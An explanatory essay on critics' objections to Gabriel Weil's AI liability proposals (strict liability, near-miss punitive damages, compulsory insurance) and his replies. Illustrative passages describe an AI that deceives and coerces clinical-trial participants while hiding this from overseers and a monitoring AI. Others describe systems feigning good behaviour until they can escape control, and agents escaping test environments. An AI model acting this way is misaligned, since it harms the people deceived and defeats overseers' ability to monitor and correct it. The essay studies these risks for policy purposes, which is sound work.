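# Objections to Gabriel Weil's AI liability proposals, and his replies

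## What Weil proposes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that lawsuits should be the main way to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. He published the idea in January 2024 and has since defended it in essays and interviews and helped design state legislation. He wants the threat of a lawsuit to discourage even catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them, or that would leave nobody to sue. Legal scholars, insurance researchers, people who work on AI safety, and policy writers who prefer other approaches have criticized parts of the plan. Their disagreements with him involve a few legal ideas that are easiest to explain with a car accident.

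### Tort law in one car accident

A pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver for a tort, which is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on insurance and AI, notes that most car collisions in the US fall under the law of negligence. Under negligence, the pedestrian has to prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by speeding or texting, and that this failure caused the injury. If the driver took reasonable care, the pedestrian gets no compensation, however bad the injury.

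Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. US courts apply it not to ordinary driving but to a few activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, two examples Weil often uses.

A pedestrian who wins a lawsuit receives compensatory damages, which cover harms such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. A court can also add punitive damages to punish or deter. Under current law, courts generally do this only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

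### Who gains and who bears the risk

Weil came to AI from climate policy, and he sees the same basic problem in both. A power station's owners and customers benefit from cheap electricity while other people breathe the smoke. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside an activity an externality. With AI, developers earn revenue and their customers save time and money, but if an AI system helps a terrorist build a bioweapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Unlike unhappy customers, these third parties can't put pressure on the developer by going to a competitor, so Weil argued in *The case for AI liability* (2025) that unless the law makes companies pay, they will spend too little on protecting third parties.

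Weil put numbers on the mismatch in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The bet is worth $50 billion on average to the company, but Weil said it is a losing one for the world. The arithmetic supports him, though not by a wide margin. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the expected loss is about $80 billion. That leaves out future generations, whom Weil would count, and the system's value to its users.

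The usual remedy for an externality is a tax, and Weil once advocated carbon taxes. For AI, he thinks lawsuits are practical but a tax is not. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because every ton does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas flood victims cannot trace a flood to a particular emitter. AI risk has no comparable unit to tax, since two systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. But when an AI system hurts somebody, the victim can often find out which system it was and who built it.

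Weil also compares liability with safety rules. To write rules, a regulator has to know which precautions work, and even the leading companies do not fully know that for advanced AI. Under liability, the company has to work this out itself, with its own money at stake.

### Where current law falls short

If ordinary tort law already did this job, Weil would have nothing to propose. He sees two gaps in it.

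One obstacle for plaintiffs is the need to prove negligence. They have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Nobody yet knows how to build a reliably safe advanced system, so in many cases there may be no such precaution. It is also hard to argue that the developer should have held the system back, because courts keep the question of reasonable care narrow, as Weil explained in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay for general readers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests before release would probably escape liability if a criminal got round the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, even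 if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

Weil doubts that products liability, the branch of tort law that covers defective goods, would help much, even though lawyers describe it as strict. Courts usually class software as a service, which products liability does not cover. In design defect cases, the plaintiff also generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil said in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this requirement raises much the same difficulty as negligence.

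The second gap concerns the size of the harm. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, and a lesser collapse might leave no working court. Even a disaster that left the courts intact but killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any insurance policy it could plausibly have bought. Weil calls the risk of such harms "uninsurable risk." Once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether the disaster might be ten times bigger.

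The threshold at which a harm counts as uninsurable is unsettled. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies now tend to have a maximum of about $10 billion, which would cover roughly a thousand deaths, whereas his paper put the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and let companies raise it. A developer that showed it could buy $100 billion of cover would owe ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would need special treatment.

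### The three remedies

Weil proposes strict liability to close the first gap. Courts could impose it by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers dynamite. The victim would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, but not that the developer should have acted differently. A company that follows established practice is safe under negligence, but under strict liability it would still pay if that practice failed to prevent harm, so it would have a reason to look for better methods or wait until someone finds them.

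To address the second gap, Weil proposes a new use of punitive damages. Since nobody can collect after an uninsurable catastrophe, he wants courts to charge for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been far worse. He calls such a case a near miss or a warning shot. The company would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm it caused.

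Weil's worked example comes from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling its human overseers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the overseers and from a less capable but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

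Weil considers this a near miss because the system was pursuing its task in a way that nobody who deployed it wanted, and was concealing this. It happened to come to light over one drug trial. A system with larger goals, or a more patient one, might have behaved well until it could do much more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably had no good reason to be confident that it would fail on such a small scale.

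Suppose there are 100 participants and each has suffered $100,000 of harm. Suppose also that the fact finder, normally a jury, concludes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. Then:

- Compensatory damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
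- Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

Each participant would receive $20.1 million and the company would pay $2.01 billion, less than half of one percent of it for injuries that anyone suffered. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the jury's figure of 0.2%. The punitive part would have been $200 million if the jury had settled on 0.02%, and $20 billion if it had settled on 2%. The example is simplified because it puts the entire risk on a single lawsuit. Weil's fuller version spreads the expected cost of the catastrophe over all the compensable cases associated with it, and his paper gives a formula for doing so.

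The third remedy is compulsory insurance. A company training or deploying an advanced system would have to carry liability cover, and more dangerous capabilities would require more cover. It could go ahead only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to put up enough capital to substitute for one. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation. He wants it because the other two remedies work only on people who believe they may have to pay. An executive who dismisses the risk of AI catastrophe, or who expects no near misses, will not worry about punitive damages. Insurers are in the business of pricing such risks and, Weil argues, will be more cautious.

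### What courts could do and what needs a statute

Strict liability is the easiest of the three for courts to adopt on their own, because the doctrine already exists. But Weil thinks current judges would find it strange to put a kind of software development in the same class as dynamite, and he does not expect them to do so by default. A state legislature could require courts to apply strict liability.

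Punitive damages would require a bigger change from judges. State courts made most of tort law and have the power to change it, but they would have to drop the malice requirement and allow awards for a harm that never occurred. They could not easily confine the change to AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Weil (2024) called these "big asks" and thought legislation was the more likely route. Compulsory insurance would require legislation in any case.

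Timing is another reason to legislate. A court has to wait for a case before it can announce a rule. Liability changes a company's behaviour when the company expects to have to pay, and if AI advances quickly, companies may have made the decisions that matter before the first lawsuit ends. The publicity for the Cognitive Revolution interview presented liability as a tool that needs no new legislation. That is a fair description of ordinary negligence suits, but not of Weil's full plan. He has said explicitly that preferring liability does not mean he prefers judge-made law.

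### From the 2024 paper to 2026

Weil makes these proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, dated 13 January 2024. Besides the three main remedies, the paper discusses some smaller ones. Courts could take a broader view of which AI harms a developer should have foreseen. They could also change how they value a lost life because, as Weil points out elsewhere, tort awards largely ignore what the life was worth to the person who lost it. And a legislature could send part of any punitive award to an AI safety fund, which would at least reduce the windfall that the clinical-trial plaintiffs collect.

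The core of Weil's proposal has hardly changed since. When he spoke at Harvard in February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) listed strict liability, insurance requirements that scale with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. His terms have stayed consistent too, though he sometimes calls uninsurable risks "practically non-compensable". In October 2026, he still argued that existing law is inadequate. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) called for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

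Weil's legislative work has been more modest than his theory. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, would make a model's developer strictly liable only if the system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

In the LessWrong post, published a month after the date on the paper, Weil wrote that he was highly confident in his account of existing US law and that other scholars disputed it only at the margin. His remedies were much more controversial, but he said most of the objections came from people who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the plan was politically feasible, rather than from people who accepted the risk and thought the plan itself was wrong.

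By August 2024 Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who took the risks of frontier AI seriously enough to want government regulation. They thought tort law could do little more than fill gaps until that regulation arrived. One of their main reasons was that tort law cannot deal adequately with very large harms.

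## Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil agrees that current tort law handles very large harms badly. He thinks judges or legislators could fix this with punitive damages for near misses. This remedy departs further from current law than his other two.

### The malice requirement and the Constitution

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US tort law that judges often follow, reserves punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because the defendant had an evil motive or was recklessly indifferent to other people's rights. A developer that ran the usual tests and believed its system was safe would rarely meet that standard, so most near misses would bring no punitive damages.

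Punitive damages may be easier to win than Weil thinks. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a developer would invite a punitive award if it defended a release by saying that it had no way to make a dangerous model safer. If he is right, some near-miss plaintiffs could win punitive damages today. But the jury would be punishing the developer's bad behaviour, and current law does not instruct juries to multiply the cost of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by its probability. Weil acknowledged in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing a punitive award on harm that never occurred.

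State law is only part of the problem, because the Supreme Court reads the Constitution's guarantee of due process as a limit on punitive awards. Three of its cases matter here:

- *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993): An oil and gas company tried to cheat a business partner out of royalties. The partner lost only $19,000, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Court let the award stand, and the leading opinion took account of what the partner would have lost if the scheme had worked.
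- *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003): The Court threw out a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.
- *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007): A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled that a jury may not use such an award to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Potential harm could still count, but only potential harm to the plaintiff.

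In Weil's clinical-trial example, each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on $100,000 of compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. Capping the ratio at 9 to 1 would limit total punitive damages to $90 million, which equals the expected harm from a 0.009% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the damages would not cover any risk above that.

*Williams* looks like the more serious difficulty. Suppose the catastrophe would certainly have killed all 100 participants. At $10 million a life, a 0.2% chance of that would be an expected loss of $2 million to them, a thousandth of the $2 billion award. Nearly all the rest of the award is for the risk to people who are not in the lawsuit.

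Weil notes that some precedents, including *TXO*, support high ratios. He told AXRP that a statute might satisfy the Court by giving companies advance notice of what they could owe. Notice would address the Court's complaint that defendants cannot predict huge awards, but not its complaint in *Williams* that a company cannot properly defend itself against people who are not in court. Weil's best response might be that a developer could bring its own experts to dispute the risk estimate, whereas a tobacco company cannot cross-examine unidentified smokers.

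### Deterrence or condemnation

Weil's case for changing the law comes from economics. A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes liability. If victims successfully sue over only one in four of the injuries a company causes, each successful plaintiff should receive four times the harm they suffered, with a quarter as compensation and the rest as punitive damages. On average, the company then pays for all the harm it does. Malice is irrelevant, because a company can escape paying for an honest mistake just as easily as for a malicious act.

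Weil treats an uninsurable catastrophe as the extreme case, in which the company always escapes paying. But charging the company for that catastrophe after a near miss goes further than Polinsky and Shavell did, because the company they describe has injured the people who never sue, and not just the plaintiffs. The difference doesn't matter for deterrence, since a company chooses its precautions before anyone knows how things will turn out, but it may well matter to a judge.

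This objection matters particularly to people who think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval. They have reason to support the malice requirement and to think it wrong to punish a company that was merely careless, or not even careless. Weil accepts that this is a common view and that his own economic approach is not the dominant one among lawyers. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether criminal law had anything similar, Weil pointed out that attempted murder carries a longer sentence than assault even if the victim's injuries are the same. The comparison supports his critics at least as much, because an assault is attempted murder only if the attacker intended to kill.

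Weil does not expect to win this argument in court. He told AXRP that judges had ignored Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is, and would probably ignore him. He still wants plaintiffs' lawyers to try, because even one state's courts could make a real difference, and if judges refuse, legislators would have a reason to act. But he admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that if the public becomes alarmed enough for politicians to consider banning or pausing AI development, making companies pay for risk will look moderate.

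Very probably no court or legislature had adopted the idea by December 2026. In February Harvard Law School advertised it as something Weil would propose, and in October he was still calling for the law to change.

### What the jury would have to work out

Even with a statute in place, a jury would have to put a price on the catastrophe. Weil gives a formula for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post written for technical researchers:

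S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S: the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N: the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, judged at the time the company trained or deployed the system.
- CP: the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT: the total compensable harm that the company should have expected the system to cause.
- EP: how closely the catastrophic risk moves with this plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
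- EA: the average of that figure across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million, so each participant's share is one hundredth. If their injuries are as closely tied to catastrophe as the average injury, EP and EA cancel out and each participant receives $20 million. If their injuries are only half as closely tied, each receives $10 million, and plaintiffs with other kinds of injury receive more.

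Juries estimate compensatory damages all the time, but N is harder to estimate. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and using tests to estimate, for each, the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If those chances are 10% and 2%, the risk is 0.2%. If the jury instead believes an expert who puts the first figure at 1%, the risk falls to 0.02% and the punitive total falls to $200 million, even though the company did the same thing.

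Weil accepts that this is difficult but does not think it defeats his proposal. Juries already hear from rival experts and set damages for pain and suffering, which nobody can measure either. Weil argues that random errors are tolerable as long as juries do not consistently award too much or too little, because companies respond to the amount they expect to pay.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the right figure is 0.2%, and juries are equally likely to be ten times too low or too high. Half the awards will be $200 million and half will be $20 billion. The average is $10.1 billion, about five times the $2 billion the company should pay.

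Juries might also hear lopsided evidence. Weil hopes that independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research will help estimate the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that many such experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models. He thinks plaintiffs could struggle to find experts willing to testify.

Weil's other reply is that regulators face the same problem. They must also estimate the size of a risk to decide how strict to be, and they must do so before a system has failed. They also have to work out which precautions would help, which a jury applying strict liability does not. He is right about that last point. But a regulator's decision is often less sensitive to the estimate than a punitive award, which changes in direct proportion to it. A safety test that costs $1 million may be worth requiring whether the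 expected harm is $200 million or $2 billion.

Weil's own rule against hindsight also makes the advantage of judging after the failure smaller than he suggests. The jury has to ask what a reasonable developer would have thought at deployment, so Weil says evaluators may use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but may not raise their risk estimates because it happened. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived 100 sick people may struggle to keep to that distinction.

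The developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of what it knew, which could discourage testing. Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have a reason not to look too hard for risks, since a record of what they found can expose them to punitive damages. Weil's formula would strengthen that reason, although it also counts what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent evaluators. A jury would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to decide whether a company had taken these steps.

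The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a way to leave juries less discretion. He would use a checklist of features that an AI system might show if it were on the way to killing everyone, such as improving itself. Each feature present in an accident would multiply the damages by a fixed amount. With a multiplier of two, three features would mean eight times the damages.

Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula seemed arbitrary. It gives every feature equal weight, and juries would still have to argue about borderline cases, such as a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving". He would rather estimate the actual risk, even if only roughly. But a borderline feature in Hanson's scheme would only double or halve the award, while experts' estimates of N could easily differ by a factor of 100. Weil agreed that a simpler formula could be very useful if someone found a good one, and that a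 legislature could write it into law.

### If near misses are rare

All this assumes that there will be a near miss to sue over. The systems that worry people most might not cause one, because a capable system that aimed to escape human control would have a strong reason to behave well until it could succeed.

Weil gave AXRP several reasons to expect some warning. A system might pursue only its current task, even if it would be caught later. It might act before it was ready because it expected its developers to retrain it soon. Or it might fail at something ambitious, for example if somebody shut it down while it was scamming people online to gather resources. None of this guarantees a warning, and Weil has said that his scheme would not work well if the people running AI companies expected near misses to be rare.

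The formula can partly make up for near misses being rare by raising the damages for each one. Suppose there was only a one-in-ten chance that the clinical-trial system would ever hurt anyone. The expected compensable harm, CT, is then $1 million instead of $10 million, and the punitive total rises to $20 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion costs the company $2 billion on average, which matches the risk it took. But Weil also suggests, as a shortcut, setting CT at the harm the system actually did. The total is then only $2 billion, and the company would have expected to pay $200 million. The damages in his worked example therefore give the company the right incentive only if the accident was certain to happen.

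Raising punitive damages stops working once the company cannot pay them. Weil has written that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only ten, the damages will probably not deter the most extreme risks. At the current insurance ceiling of about $10 billion, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover about a million deaths and ten would cover 10,000, while covering human extinction would take eight million near misses. The threat of punitive damages might still make a company more careful about extinction, but the damages could not come close to reflecting the full risk.

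A company could also prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that a developer that notices a worrying failure can cheaply train the system out of that particular behaviour, which almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. He replies that his formula gives weight to EP, the link between the injury and the catastrophe, so the largest awards would go to plaintiffs whose injuries a company could best prevent by making the system safer in general. Reducing the number of injuries also would not reduce the total award. If the clinical-trial system had been expected to harm 50 people instead of 100, with the same catastrophic risk, each would receive $40 million and the company would still owe $2 billion. But a company with a cheap fix would aim to eliminate the injuries altogether, and it would then owe nothing because nobody could sue. Weil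 acknowledges this exception.

Even an obvious warning may not lead to a lawsuit. In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments in several incidents. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover harm from such escapes, but he also describes a case it currently misses. A model repeatedly gets into someone's online database without damaging anything, but the owner has to spend a lot of money investigating and improving security. If the owner has no tort claim, a court has no award to which it could add punitive damages.

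Weil's main safeguard is compulsory insurance. A regulator would set the amount of cover by estimating the worst harm a system could do. He was thinking of companies such as Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not really believe in extinction risk.

This works if the developer is wrong about the danger. If near misses are rare, the insurer has little reason to worry either, because it will seldom have to pay for one and its policy limit caps what it could lose in a catastrophe. Weil concedes that developers and insurers might then rationally accept too much risk, and in that case he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so a statute would have to change that rule for insurers to have a stake in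 the awards.

### Charging before anything goes wrong

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes charging for the risk without waiting for an accident. Trout has four objections to Weil's scheme. First, it is unprecedented, might violate due process and would change all of tort law. Second, harms linked to catastrophe may be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the link inconsistently and miss much of the available information. Fourth, a company can learn little about what to fix from the threat of an unpredictable award years later, so it might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

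Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and would survey experts, including the developers, to estimate how likely they are.

Developers would want to play down the risk, so Trout uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The government pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest will earn the most by being honest themselves. Trout would also make sure that most of the experts had no ties to the industry, and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

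The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four companies would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single company would get nothing extra.

This requires no near miss, plaintiff or jury, but it still depends on somebody's estimate of the risk. The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, which doesn't help if their honest answers are wrong. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. He criticizes the government's nuclear indemnity scheme for basing its fees on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own scheme would have a similar flaw unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

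Trout thanks Weil for feedback on the paper, but Weil does not seem to have published a reply. Trout describes the fee as a kind of tax, and Weil had already told AXRP that he doubted a tax on AI risk would work. He said that nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before it is deployed, and that if a government could measure this, it might just decide whether to allow the system instead of taxing it.

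## Strict liability and the fear of deterring useful AI

Strict liability, the first of Weil's three remedies, does not require a jury to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that never happened. The usual objection is that strict liability would discourage useful AI. Weil gave his fullest reply in a 2024 exchange in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security.

### The Lawfare exchange

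Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, thought lawsuits would remain useful once the US regulated advanced AI, but they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. A victim whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Most lawsuits settle, so courts rarely get the chance to clarify the law. And the companies keenest to release a system may be those that most underestimate its dangers, in which case the threat of damages will not deter them much.

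They were less hostile to strict liability than Weil's reply suggests. They worried that it would deter AI that does more good than harm, because developers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. But they also thought it might suit cases where negligence is hard to judge or prove, and concluded that the right mix of strict liability and negligence needed more study.

### Paying for all the harm but keeping part of the benefit

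Weil replied that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is true if the developer collects all the benefits. But suppose releasing a model is worth $100 million, of which the developer keeps $30 million as profit and everyone else gains $70 million. Suppose also that the developer has taken reasonable care, so it would owe nothing under negligence.

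| Expected harm to third parties | Net gain to society | Developer's result under strict liability | Developer's result under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $80 million | Gains $10 million, releases | Gains $30 million, releases |
| $40 million | $60 million | Loses $10 million, does not release | Gains $30 million, releases |
| $120 million | −$20 million | Loses $90 million, does not release | Gains $30 million, releases |

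In the middle row, strict liability stops a release that would have left society $60 million better off. This happens whenever the expected harm is more than the developer's profit but less than the total benefit. In the bottom row, negligence allows a release that does more harm than good. Anyone who shares Weil's view that advanced AI is very dangerous has more reason to worry about the bottom row.

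Weil accepts that developers do not capture all the benefits of AI. He thinks this would justify sparing them liability only if the public would lose more in benefits than it would gain in reduced harm, and if there were no better way to reward the benefits. Often a developer could make its system safer and still release it. Suppose a $15 million precaution would cut the expected harm in the middle row from $40 million to $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer would take the precaution and make $5 million, and society would gain $75 million instead of $60 million. Under negligence, the developer would have no financial reason to take the precaution unless a court was likely to know about it and expect the developer to take it.

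### Subsidies

Weil would reward public benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Protection from lawsuits is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it is worth most to the companies that do the most harm. In the example, a $70 million grant for releasing the model would leave the developer $60 million ahead in the middle row and $20 million behind in the bottom row, matching society's net gain or loss. The developer would then release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second, which is the right choice in both.

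When Ramakrishnan returned to the subject in 2026, he noted that Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies, but doubted that a government could administer them for a technology with so many uses. He also pointed out that a general grant would not change how a developer wants its model to answer a particular question.

Suppose each answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $1 in total and earns the developer 5 cents, but carries 10 cents of expected harm because a few people will use it to hurt themselves. A strictly liable developer would lose 5 cents on every answer, so it would train the model to refuse, no matter how large its grant was. Only a subsidy for such answers would help, and Ramakrishnan does not expect a legislature to create one.

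Weil does not seem to have published a reply to this. The Rhode Island bill he helped design would avoid the problem in many cases, because it excludes harm that the user intended and covers only conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. A pharmacist who correctly explains a safe dose has not committed a tort, and neither has a doctor who makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis, another of Ramakrishnan's examples. But the bill does this by bringing back a question about reasonable care, now applied to the AI system's behaviour instead of the developer's.

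### When full liability is too much

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has modelled a related problem, though he was not responding to Weil. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In the model, AI companies sell the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders. A higher price saves resources because attackers and defenders put in less effort, without changing how often attacks succeed, but it also prices out some ordinary users. Compensation has another drawback, because targets who expect it defend themselves less and attackers make more money.

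Gans finds that if only one company sells the service and everyone's access to it for cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be worthwhile but full liability never is, as long as the service is worth providing at all. Liability does better when companies compete and can add guardrails that leave productive uses intact. It may then be better for society if every company has guardrails, but each company is tempted to remove its own if liability is too low. High liability can keep the guardrails in place if there are enough productive users. A rule requiring guardrails would make liability unnecessary, which supports the position of van der Merwe and his co-authors.

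Gans's model applies poorly to the disasters Weil worries about most, because it concerns attacks that the target can defend against, and most people could do little to protect themselves from an engineered pandemic. But the model gives another reason to doubt that making developers pay for all the harm would discourage only AI that does more harm than good.

### Who has to decide what care was reasonable

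Weil also argues that under strict liability, courts don't have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken. He added in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that negligence has "no purchase" when nobody knows how to prevent a system's behaviour.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer, when sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. If a chatbot plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer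 negligence from the malfunction alone.

This would help the victims of obvious malfunctions. *Lance* may not help the victims of a model that is useful to millions of people but occasionally does something terrible, because such a model is not so harmful that no one should use it.

Negligence also requires the plaintiff to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, a step that strict liability would remove. Weil thinks plaintiffs will often be unable to show this for systems that even their developers do not understand. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, if a company failed to warn people about a danger, some courts presume that the plaintiff would have heeded a warning.

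### Incentives to find better precautions

Weil's last argument for strict liability is that it rewards developers for improving on established safety practice. He wrote that his opponents acknowledged that only strict liability does this, but they had not gone that far. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that strict liability gives especially clear incentives to do more than regulation requires, but that negligence liability can also encourage this when industry standards are higher than the legal minimum. Weil's basic point still holds, because a method that nobody has invented cannot be an industry standard.

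Ramakrishnan argues that the advantage can switch to negligence when an accident would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could do $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three levels of safety spending:

- $10 million leaves a 1% chance of disaster.
- $50 million leaves a 0.5% chance.
- $200 million leaves a 0.1% chance.

Society would want the developer to spend $200 million. But under strict liability the most it can lose is its $5 billion, so raising its spending from $10 million to $50 million would reduce its expected loss by only $25 million, and it will spend $10 million. Under negligence, spending $50 million might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. That is less than the $60 million total of spending $10 million and facing an expected loss of $50 million.

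Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the safer levels, but the numbers support this only for the second. If the jury required the developer to have spent at least $200 million, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and take the risk. Compulsory insurance for the whole $200 billion would solve the problem under either rule, if insurers would sell it and could tell how safe each developer was.

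He also worries about developers that publish their model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what people do with it. If it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability and negligence therefore both give the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release, but under negligence a court could count that choice against the developer.

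### Liability compared with regulation

Weil also argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk. Regulators know less about frontier AI than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Companies that expect to pay for accidents would probably take the clearly worthwhile precautions even without rules. A regulator can require a known precaution but has no good way to make companies keep looking for new ones.

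Van der Merwe and his co-authors agree that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than one federal agency. But Weil's comparison assumes that companies expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. If most fraud victims never find out that an AI system was involved, the developer will pay for only a small part of the harm. A rule requiring a safeguard against fraud does not depend on victims finding out.

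### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if AI development counts as abnormally dangerous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care.

In 2024, Cecil Abungu and co-authors argued that AI safety advocates should stop promoting strict liability and instead work out specific legal duties for developers. They were writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk debate policy. They wrote that even Weil accepted that advanced AI was "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity.

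Weil complained in the comments that this misrepresented him. He quoted his paper, which says that training frontier models takes so much computing power that it is clearly not in common use, and that reasonable care may well not reduce the risk enough. He had conceded only that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not reach this result, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation."

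Weil's complaint is fair, because he thinks AI development belongs in the category. But he and his critics have similar views on what courts are likely to do.

Abungu and co-authors distinguished AI from dynamite and wild animals, which have already hurt people and which everyone agrees are dangerous. They wrote that AI has not caused a global catastrophe and that experts disagree about whether it will. They added that AI could benefit society as a whole, not just the companies that build it. The lack of a past catastrophe is not decisive under the *Restatement*, which requires a foreseeable risk, not a past disaster. The disagreement among experts matters more, because a judge would have to be persuaded that the risk is highly significant.

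Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. Gun makers, for example, are not strictly liable for shootings. That comparison is weaker for a model that never leaves the developer's servers. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to argue that the activity is uncommon.

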